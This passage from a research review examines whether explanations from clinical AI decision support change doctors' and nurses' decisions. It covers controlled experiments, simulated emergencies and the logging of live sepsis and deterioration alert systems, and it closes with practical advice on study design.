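Panigutti's explanation coloured the past diagnoses that had most influenced the prediction, showed missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing. Many participants were dissatisfied with it, and one doctor complained that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process". Participants changed their estimates more with the explanation than without it, but did not report greater trust.

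Each person saw only two patients, and the advice was always correct, so giving it more weight was always an improvement in this experiment. The paper reports randomising the order of the two screens but not which patient went with which screen, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the patients.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) suggests that the kind of explanation also affects whether clinicians accept advice. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about six patients who might need blood products for surgery, before and after seeing advice. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with the result and a SHAP chart. A chart of contributions leaves the clinician to work out why each factor matters medically, and a clinical explanation may provide that reason.

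| | Laxar and colleagues | Panigutti and colleagues | SHAP comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 hospital doctors | 28 health workers, mostly nurses | 63 surgeons and physicians |
| Task | Estimate survival | Estimate risk of a heart attack | Decide on blood products before surgery |
| Explanation | Chart with random values | Coloured diagnoses and written summary | SHAP chart or clinical explanation |
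| Measure | Weight of advice | Weight of advice | Acceptance of the advice |
| More influence with explanation? | No | Yes | Yes, with the clinical explanation |

### Earlier results on doses, biased models and X-rays

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The experiment compared doses chosen with no model, with advice alone, and with advice and an explanation. Each doctor also saw some patients with a chart of the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, to test whether any extra information would have the same effect as information from the AI.

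The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of unaided doctors. Adding an explanation had no detectable further effect. The average shift with an explanation was 85 millilitres an hour for fluids, and for the blood pressure drug it was the same as without one. The other doctors' doses had no statistically clear effect on prescriptions.

That explanation may have been too weak to matter. The model sorted patients into groups and recommended a dose for each group, and the explanation listed the five readings on which the patient was most typical of the group. It didn't show why the dose suited those patients, and some doctors found the listed readings physiologically implausible. Because there was no agreed correct dose, the experiment could measure influence on prescriptions but not whether they improved. Doctors' ratings of how useful the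 explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a bad model. In their 2023 JAMA study, as CLP Magazine reported it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points when it gave only its ratings and by 4.4 points when it also highlighted regions of the chest X-ray, so the highlights added 1.5 points.

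The researchers also trained biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the highlights did not prevent this even when they marked something irrelevant, such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was in effect using the patient's age, and then discount its rating. A rushed clinician would have even less opportunity to do this.

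In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the accuracy of the advice from the accuracy of the explanation. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with advice alone and 20 each with advice plus highlights, written explanations or both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation was factually correct, and the researchers split the explanations into two groups at the middle score.

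| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

An explanation helps in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases because it is as good or as bad as the advice. In a misleading case, the text might correctly describe a shadow in the lung while the model names the wrong disease. The alert for the man with the convulsion would be misleading in the same way if he had no infection.

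Across all the cases, no format clearly changed accuracy. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with highlights and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. In misleading cases, written explanations made people about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than no explanation did. Combining text and highlights raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Mismatched explanations tended to do harm, and a hospital can't limit itself to cases where the two match.

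Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the four conditions for each person, required breaks between them, and described each as a different AI model so that opinions of one would not affect opinions of the next. They also asked after every case how useful the explanation had been, partly to encourage people to engage with it. Decisions took 36 seconds with advice alone and 43 seconds when a text explanation was added. Clinicians who did not expect to be asked about the explanation, and who had other patients waiting, might have read much less of it.

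Participants nevertheless ranked the written explanations as their favourite format and the highlights as their least favourite. They also thought the model with highlights was less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made them equally accurate.

### Language-model explanations of skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested text from a language model on a much larger scale in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. According to HospiMedica, Nature Medicine published the study on August 4, 2026, under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. A separate image model made the predictions. Each participant saw its predictions and confidence in only one format: alone, with a heat map, with similar images or with an explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

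The 623 lay participants judged whether 12 skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. The advice was right for 10 images and wrong for two. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their unaided judgements:

| Lay participants | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
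| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the largest overall gain but also did the most harm when the advice was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because five-sixths of the advice was right: 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the advantage would disappear when the advice was right less than about 58% of the time.

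The content of the written explanations seems to have mattered little to lay people. When the advice was correct, those given explanations that dermatologists rated as poor were 11.7 points more accurate than those given poor heat maps. In one case the image model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the language model in effect supported the wrong diagnosis by describing the mole in terms of the standard warning signs of melanoma.

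The study also gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to type in possible diagnoses for 12 cases drawn from dozens of skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the explanation, though.

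Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians did best with only the prediction and that they caught the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy was highest with only the prediction, but each format had fewer than 40 physicians, so chance could have produced the ranking. Whether they caught the mistakes is also uncertain, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn, and their accuracy could not have fallen far. A task on which they did well unaided would better test whether they can resist bad advice.

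Xu and colleagues also varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Experiments that always ask people to answer before seeing the suggestion may therefore underestimate the harm from wrong suggestions.

Another study of language models, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), had a more favourable result. Physicians received radiology vignettes with diagnoses from a language model. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 7.2% compared with the same kind of output without an explanation (p = 0.040), and by more compared with a list of alternative diagnoses. The language model explained its own diagnosis, whereas GPT-4V justified another model's. Perhaps the physicians could follow the steps and find errors in the reasoning. The studies also differed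 in task and specialty, and neither estimate is precise enough to establish whether such text helps doctors in general.

### Brain scans with annotations

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial published in The Lancet Digital Health. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had described the same experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

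In Yesil's headline result, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with unaided reading. This figure includes the effect of the prediction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations. It also leaves out the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong.

The preprint's more relevant finding is that annotations reduced under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. The comparison must be with the unannotated prediction, because readers without any advice have none to reject. Annotations may have helped by showing readers where to look for a bleed they would otherwise have missed, in which case they work partly as more detailed advice.

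Gaube and colleagues concluded that under-reliance harmed performance more than over-reliance did. The mix of cases favours that conclusion. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice and follows 30% of the wrong advice makes four errors of under-reliance and three of over-reliance. If only 30 of the 50 predictions were correct, the same reader would make three errors of under-reliance and six of over-reliance.

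Correct annotated advice saved about 1.8 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment varied the AI support but not the time available, so it can't show whether hurried readers would still have used the annotations.

### When doctors adapt the advice

Treatment decisions often have several parts, and a doctor can accept one part of a recommendation and change another. Most of these studies, however, treat advice as something clinicians either follow or reject, or move towards along a single scale. Sivaraman and colleagues studied partial acceptance in 228 US critical care physicians, who each chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans in four to six complex sepsis cases. Five experts had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

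The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician had no advice for one randomly chosen case.

| | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
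| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, so they did not follow it blindly. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the recommendation helped them. Physicians working unaided scored 47.1%, and the 9-point difference between the two groups was not statistically clear (p = 0.077). Physicians did clearly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid.

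The researchers arranged the plans on a grid to see how physicians used poor recommendations, with the amount of fluid along one side and the number of blood pressure drugs along the other. A plan was adjacent to the AI's if it matched on one side and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no drug, a physician who would have given one drug and no fluid might now give both the drug and the fluid. An accept-or-reject measure would count this as a rejection, even though the advice changed the treatment.

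When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians in the same cases. When it was good, they chose one 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. The two shifts clearly differed, though the increase for poor advice could by itself be due to chance (p = 0.09). Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation and suggest that disagreeing with a recommendation prompted physicians to think again.

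When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. This may partly be due to chance, because there were only six cases. If the best plan was next to the AI's in several of them, anyone who moved part of the way would have chosen it. The researchers also didn't record what each physician would have done before seeing the advice, so they inferred adaptation by comparing groups. In written comments, only seven participants said the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient.

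The experiment varied the format of the advice but didn't compare the same recommendation with and without reasons, so the results can't be attributed to an explanation. It also didn't randomise deadlines, and physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Adapting a plan probably takes more thought than accepting or rejecting it, so a shorter time limit might push physicians towards a simpler response. Researchers could test this in a 2 × 2 design by recording how much physicians changed each part of the plan.

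## Testing decision support in simulated emergencies

In a simulated emergency, clinicians treat a mannequin or an actor in a room equipped like a real ward, and the patient gets better or worse as they work. In a written case, by contrast, the doctor gets every fact at once and the patient stays the same until the doctor answers. Simulation therefore lets researchers observe whether a busy doctor sees an explanation in time, and who in the room reads it.

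Suppose researchers turn the case of the man with the convulsion into a simulation. A paramedic mentions the convulsion while wheeling him in. Over the next five minutes, the doctor examines him, puts in a drip and answers a question about another patient. Then the blood results arrive and the sepsis alert appears with its list of factors. A written version of the case would put the convulsion and the lactate a few lines apart, but in the simulation the doctor has to remember the paramedic's remark while doing other tasks. She may therefore miss a connection she would easily have made at a desk.

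Delay also has consequences in a simulation, because the mannequin's blood pressure can fall while the team is still reading. Researchers can add distractions too. In the simulated resuscitations described in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), actors playing relatives cried, shouted at the team and interrupted with questions.

Nobody can be harmed in a simulation, and clinicians expect something to go wrong, so they may take an alert more seriously than they would after a dozen false alarms on a shift. A mannequin can't turn blue or feel hot, so someone has to tell the team about such signs. Simulations also don't necessarily create time pressure. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report further results from the simulation in which doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They acknowledge that it could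 not fully reproduce the competing priorities of a real unit, and they set no deadline.

### Trauma decisions with a countdown

The experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* falls between a written case and a full simulation. Its 35 participants came from six US health systems. One was a nurse practitioner, and the rest were surgeons, emergency doctors and intensive care doctors. Many of the doctors were still in training. Each participant watched 12 recorded cases online, based on injured children treated at a Washington hospital. For each child, they decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery.

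A recording, 91 seconds long on average, gave the ambulance crew's report and then the findings of a colleague examining the child. A countdown ran from the start of the recording until 30 seconds after it ended. Participants had no support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as they were reported and highlighted abnormal ones, which is called information synthesis in the paper. In the other six, the display also showed predicted risks and a recommendation on each treatment once the recording had ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made 75% of them correct.

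They dropped the decisions of one participant who had trouble playing the videos, which left 816.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Synthesis v. no support | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Synthesis and recommendations v. no support | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |
| Synthesis and recommendations v. synthesis | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise accuracy from 55% to about 69%. Synthesis with recommendations was clearly better than no support, while synthesis alone was not clearly better. But only the last comparison isolates the effect of the recommendations and risks, and its interval includes 1, so the recommendations may have added nothing.

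The kind of support had no detectable effect on how long participants took to decide. The countdown ran out before they answered in only eight of the 816 decisions. Every group had a countdown, so the experiment can't show how much it hurried participants.

### Answers that came before the advice

Many participants chose an answer before the report ended. In about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer before hearing any examination findings. The recommendations appeared only when the report ended, often too late to inform the first answer.

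| What the participant did | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Answered and moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Answered before it appeared and kept that answer | 139 | 55 |
| Answered, or changed the answer, after it appeared | 62 | 15 |
| Ran out of time without answering | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant never saw it. In another 139, it may have reassured them but didn't change their answer. The other 62 answers came after the recommendation, and 44 of them were correct. Even if the recommendation led to all 44, it would have helped in only 14% of the 306 decisions. Only 15 answers came after a wrong recommendation, which is too few to measure over-reliance.

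The accuracy figures are also a reason for caution about what the recommendations achieved. Final answers given during the report, before any recommendation had appeared, were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with synthesis alone. For answers given after the report, the figures were 68% and 65%, so the gap was smaller once the recommendations had appeared.

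Part of this gap comes from how the answers were grouped. In 16 decisions, participants corrected a wrong early answer after a recommendation appeared, so the early group left out those mistakes. Including them lowers the 64% to about 61%. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the recommendations could not have caused it directly.

### Logging the order of decision and display

To find out whether an explanation arrived in time, researchers need to record when it appeared, when the clinician first answered, when they changed their answer, and when they moved on. In a simulation suite, researchers can take these times from video and screen recordings that share one clock. A doctor often decides before giving an order, so it also helps to record earlier signs of the decision, such as asking a nurse to fetch a drug.

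The software should keep the same log for the group that gets no explanation, including the moment when one would have appeared. Researchers can then compare the decisions still open at that moment in both groups. This comparison is fair if the groups had the same experience up to then and clinicians didn't know whether an explanation was coming, since some who knew might have waited for it.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used hidden output in a similar way. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant, made by an organization listed among the authors' affiliations, suggested diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the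 time if the suggestion was visible and 39% if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, readers might have attributed the whole 56% to the assistant, although doctors often made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion.

An explanation that appears late has a smaller average effect, as does one that doctors seldom look at. If an explanation raises accuracy by 6 percentage points when the doctor has not yet decided, and two-thirds of decisions are still open when it appears, the average effect is 4 points. Detecting a 4-point effect takes about 2.25 times as many clinicians as detecting a 6-point effect. A hospital would gain 4 points with the display as it stands, and might gain 6 by showing the explanation sooner.

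### An extra group to test an explanation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested information and recommendations, but not the effect of adding an explanation to fixed advice. The synthesis could have served as an explanation, since it showed findings that the risk models used. One doctor interviewed during its design said it let users "peek under the hood of the model". But every participant who saw a recommendation also saw the synthesis, so the experiment can't show whether the synthesis changed how they used the recommendation.

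A fourth condition could keep the synthesis, risks and recommendations unchanged and add one line of reasons, such as "Transfusion advised: falling blood pressure, fast heart rate, pelvic injury". The line would appear at the same time as the recommendation, and researchers would compare this condition with the one that had recommendations but no reasons. Removing the synthesis from some of the cases with recommendations would be a poorer test, because it would change more than the explanation. The synthesis also helps doctors keep track of the case from the beginning.

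### Anaesthetic teams in a simulated crisis

The trauma participants worked alone, but a doctor in an emergency usually has colleagues who can also see the screen. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) studied 14 teams of one anaesthetist and one anaesthetic nurse at a German university hospital. They randomly assigned seven teams to use a decision support display and seven to work without it.

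Every team took over care of an anaesthetised mannequin during an appendix operation, while two actors played the surgeons. Two minutes later, the mannequin's heart rate rose and its oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs. Its early signs fit many other conditions. The scenario ended when the team ordered dantrolene, the drug that treats the reaction.

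The display was a touchscreen above the patient. When the team entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen listed its symptoms in order of importance, with green boxes for symptoms that were present, grey for those that were absent, and blue for those the team had to check. Six alternative diagnoses appeared below the symptoms, ranked by probability, with their own boxes. A researcher in the next room secretly updated the boxes to imitate an automatic system.

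Wolf and colleagues then analysed video of what people did and said. In one team, the anaesthetist was preparing an infusion, so the nurse typed in the diagnosis and read the first symptoms aloud. The anaesthetist listened, joined her at the screen and read out the next ones. In another, the anaesthetist wondered about sepsis, and the nurse counted the green boxes for each diagnosis to argue for malignant hyperthermia. The anaesthetist then agreed to start treatment. The boxes were the system's reasons for its ranking, and in both teams the anaesthetist heard some of them from the nurse.

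Without the display, anaesthetists more often telephoned a senior doctor and explained their reasons for the diagnosis, while the nurse heard only one side of the call. Some of these teams never ordered the blood gas test that helps to confirm malignant hyperthermia. All seven teams with the display ordered it, probably because some of the boxes could be checked only that way. But the teams with the display were slower to take simple precautions such as turning off the anaesthetic gas, the likely trigger. The display seems to have focused them on getting the diagnosis right at the expense of early treatment.

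Teams took an average of 545 seconds to decide with the display and 519 seconds without it. With only seven teams in each group, the 95% interval around this difference extends about four and a half minutes either way, so the display could have made decisions several minutes faster or slower. Nurses reported a lower workload with the display, but the difference for anaesthetists was unclear.

The experiment compared the whole display with no display, so it can't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the ranked diagnoses. In addition, the teams already suspected the right diagnosis. Counting green boxes could be a poor argument when the suspected diagnosis is wrong, because it gives a minor symptom the same weight as a decisive one.

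### Treating the team as one participant

Tracking only the anaesthetist's eyes would have missed the reasons that the nurse read aloud. A better record would cover whether anyone looked at the explanation or spoke about it, and whether the decision-maker responded. Researchers should code the same events in teams that see the advice without reasons, since nurses might read the advice aloud in those teams too.

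Colleagues can also reverse a doctor's decision. In the simulation by Festor et al., a researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about an unsafe AI dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the dose to accepting it. Most kept their original decision, but they might have found it harder to resist an argument from someone they knew and trusted.

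When team members share a display and a decision, researchers should randomise whole teams and count each team's decision once. In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) randomised 18 teams, each with a leader and two nurses, to treat a simulated child in cardiac arrest using either a pocket card or a system of headsets, a tablet and a wall screen that prompted the next steps. The 54 participants provide 18 values for anything a team does together, such as the time it takes to give a drug.

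Measures taken from each person, such as workload, provide somewhat more information than that, depending on how alike teammates are:

effective number of people = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of people, m the number in each team and r the correlation between teammates. With 54 people in teams of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 27.

Such small numbers make it easy to see differences between roles that aren't there. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the system reduced workload for leaders and for the nurses keeping records, but not for those preparing drugs. The reductions were 15.0, 13.7 and 12.8 points respectively, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last was not statistically significant, but it is so close to the others that the study gives little reason to think the nurses preparing drugs benefited less.

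### Practical choices

The patient's deterioration can follow a fixed script or depend on what the team does. Cheng's team used a fixed script of three four-minute stages and revealed the cause of the cardiac arrest after six and a half minutes, whatever the participants had done. This gives every team the same time and information, but participants may notice that their treatment makes no difference to the patient. In Wolf's scenario, the team's actions affected when the patient's condition became life-threatening. This is more realistic, but an explanation that delays a team may also leave it with a sicker patient and less time. To test an explanation, researchers could keep the patient's course fixed until the decision and let it depend on the treatment afterwards.

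Researchers need to pilot the timing of the alert. If most doctors order antibiotics within four minutes, an alert at minute five will come too late to influence most of those orders. But an alert at minute one would make no sense if it mentioned lactate before the blood result was back. Researchers could make the result available earlier too, or study a later decision, such as whether to continue the antibiotics.

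Doctors who have received deliberately wrong advice need a debriefing before they leave. Otherwise they might remember an unsafe dose as a reasonable one, or distrust a similar product at their own hospital. Festor's team told all the doctors afterwards that the recommendations were invented. Researchers should first ask doctors what they noticed and why they acted as they did, because their accounts may change once they know which advice was wrong. The researchers can then explain each error and the right treatment, and ask the doctors not to tell colleagues who haven't taken part yet.

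A debriefing can also reveal problems that the main measurements miss. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 specialists to lead the treatment of a simulated child with a diabetic emergency, with help from a chatbot. In structured debriefings and a questionnaire, the specialists described long answers that they had to filter and check when they were busiest. Nobody treated the case without the chatbot, so the study can't show how much the chatbot added to their mental load, but shortening the explanations would be sensible before a larger trial.

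The more realistic the setting, the fewer cases each clinician can usually complete.

| | Setting | Cases per participant | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Operating theatre with a team | 1 | About 11 minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Resuscitation room with a team | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive care room | 6 | About 7 minutes planned |
| *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* | Online recordings | 12 | Up to about 2 minutes |

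Festor's team gave every doctor safe advice in the first of six cases, to build some trust in the system, and unsafe advice in two of the other five. Suppose 40 doctors work through cases arranged this way and half of them also see explanations. Each group then makes 40 decisions with wrong advice. If doctors follow that advice about half the time, the 95% interval around the difference between the groups extends about 22 percentage points either way, so the experiment would miss most realistic effects on over-reliance. Researchers could use a simulation of this size to find out whether the explanation arrives in time and who reads it, and then measure its effect on decisions in a second study with many more clinicians and shorter recorded cases.

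## Measuring use during real patient care

Researchers have to study live care to find out how clinicians treat explanations after months of seeing the same kind of alert. A 2026 review, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found that only eight of 20 studies had tested AI decision support in live or prospective settings, mostly at single centres.

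Live designs range from ones that leave care untouched to ones that change what whole wards see.

| Design | What changes for clinicians | What it can show about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing | Whether the explanation would arrive before the decision |
| Observation and interviews | A researcher is present | Who reads it, and what they make of it |
| Log analysis | Nothing, if the product is already in use | When and how often people open it |
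| Small early evaluation | A few clinicians start using the product | Practical problems with the display |
| Randomised display | Some alerts come without the explanation | Whether it changes decisions |
| Cluster or stepped-wedge trial | Whole groups of clinicians or wards get different versions | Whether it changes decisions, including through talk between colleagues |

### Running the model silently

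In silent running, or shadow mode, the software produces alerts and explanations from live patient records but does not show them to the clinicians. Researchers compare the time of each hidden alert with the time of the doctor's orders. If a hospital's sepsis model produces 500 hidden alerts in a month, and 200 of them come after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, showing the explanations for those 200 alerts could not have influenced the orders.

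A model can look accurate but alert too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems use. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. The paper concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A list of the factors behind such a model's predictions would partly repeat what doctors already think.

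Running the model with its output hidden from clinicians also shows how often they already do what it would have advised. Doctors can review a sample of the hidden explanations and count how many cite an abnormal reading caused by something other than the predicted condition, such as a raised lactate after a convulsion. Neither measure shows how clinicians would respond to an explanation.

### Watching clinicians and asking them

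A researcher who follows a doctor through a shift can see a nurse read an alert aloud or a colleague point at the screen. However, the doctor may focus more on alerts because someone is watching, and one observer sees few of them. Interviews cover more clinicians and let them explain their reasons, although people often misjudge what influenced them.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). All of them used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model, at a 285-bed US hospital. The alert page listed the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones. The developers chose these by replacing each value with the population average and ranking the measurements by how much the predicted risk changed.

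Clinicians had little time to explore the feature importance and did not expect that understanding the system's logic for one patient would change their decision. They had come to trust TREWS through experience, colleagues' recommendations and studies of how well it worked.

Clinicians at two other US hospitals were more interested in the reasons. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 users of CONCERN, which estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate. It bases the estimate on how nurses document care, including the content of their notes and how often they record vital signs. Clinicians see a green, yellow or red circle, and can click on it to see five categories of factors and how much each contributed. Many wanted to know which single value had turned a patient's circle yellow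 or red, but a model of this kind often can't provide that. Others needed little detail because they treated the score as one piece of information among many.

Clinicians may need different amounts of explanation from the two systems. A doctor can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient, and TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so there was usually something to find. An increase in nursing notes is harder to check at the bedside. Both interview studies included researchers with ties to the developers. Schwartz's interviewees knew that she worked with the CONCERN team, and Suchi Saria, one of Henry's co-authors, was chief executive of Bayesian Health.

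Some nurses told Schwartz that they had changed their documentation, or would change it, to make the score match their own impression of the patient. An explanation that names the inputs could encourage this. In a long trial, the groups with and without explanations might then start to receive different advice, because clinicians who saw explanations had changed the data used to produce it.

### What the log should record

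For each alert, the software should record when it generated the alert, when the alert appeared on each person's screen, and when anyone opened the explanation. All the computers involved need synchronized clocks. The software should also record related orders and overrides, with the reason given. Each entry needs a code for the user and the user's role, and the log should keep the exact advice and explanation, because software updates can change both.

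This invented log is for the man with the convulsion:

| Time | Event | User |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Software generates alert, 38% risk | – |
| 02:16:40 | Alert appears on screen | Nurse |
| 02:16:52 | List of factors opened | Nurse |
| 02:17:30 | Antibiotics ordered | Doctor |
| 02:19:10 | Alert appears on screen | Doctor |
| 02:19:13 | Alert overridden, "already treated" | Doctor |

The doctor ordered antibiotics before the alert reached her screen, but without the last column, a researcher might conclude that a clinician read the list and ordered them 38 seconds later. She may have decided at the bedside before the software generated the alert. Or the nurse may have told her what was on the list, in which case the explanation influenced her even though she never opened it.

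The log can't distinguish between these possibilities. The trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* notes that care teams consistently make decisions in conversation while referring to decision support, and that the patient's record doesn't reliably capture a colleague's influence. Observing a sample of shifts would show how often colleagues pass on explanations aloud.

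An explanation can also stay open with nobody reading it, so the log should record when the screen locks or the user switches to another patient.

Overrides are ambiguous too. A doctor may dismiss an alert because it covers the record she needs, then examine the patient and order antibiotics ten minutes later. Researchers should track orders for a fixed period after every alert, however the doctor responded to it.

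To study time pressure, researchers also need to know how busy the doctor was. Useful measures include the number of patients under her care, the number waiting and the number of alerts she has had in the past hour. The software should record these when it generates the alert, before the explanation can affect how quickly she works. Researchers should take the hour of the shift from the rota, since doctors may log in late or stay on after their shift ends.

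If every shift starts at 8 a.m., the ninth hour always starts at 4 p.m., and researchers can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of afternoon crowding. Staggered shifts make them easier to separate. Even then, patients may be sicker during busy periods, so if clinicians open explanations at a lower rate, lack of time isn't necessarily the reason.

Logs are easier to interpret alongside interviews, because researchers can see when use fell and ask people why. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combines system data from eight months of consultations with the views of 42 staff members to study a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics.

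### Logs from sepsis and deterioration systems

Hospitals with deployed systems already have much of this information, but published figures rarely concern the explanation. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall. The evaluation page also contained the starred factors, so they were probably visible to clinicians for most alerts, but a clinician could complete an evaluation without looking at them. Nearly half of the alerts had no evaluation in the first hour, by which time some doctors may have started treatment.

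*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 89%, because acknowledging an alert is not the same as evaluating a patient. But if an explanation had appeared only after acknowledgement, staff there would not have seen it for most alerts.

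CONCERN's logs come closer to counting views of an explanation, because clinicians have to open a separate screen for the details. In *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Lee, Cato and colleagues counted how often clinicians opened this screen during a trial at four hospitals, and found no significant differences by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. The study was about fairness, so it did not compare quiet and busy shifts. Clinicians may also have opened the screen for reasons other than seeing the factors behind the score, since the dashboard that Schwartz and colleagues describe also has a chart of the patient's earlier scores.

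Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues compared CONCERN with usual care in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. The risk of death in hospital was about 36% lower with the system (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% interval 0.532 to 0.778). Clinicians in the usual-care group had neither the coloured score nor the factors behind it, so the benefit could have come entirely from the coloured score.

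The best-known result for TREWS has a similar limitation. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded faster when sepsis was obvious or the ward was quiet. The comparison also doesn't involve the starred factors.

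There seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians view the contributing factors in these systems as their workload rises. The hospitals could probably calculate this from data they already have, at least where the factors appear on a separate screen.

### Early evaluations and the decline of SHAKED

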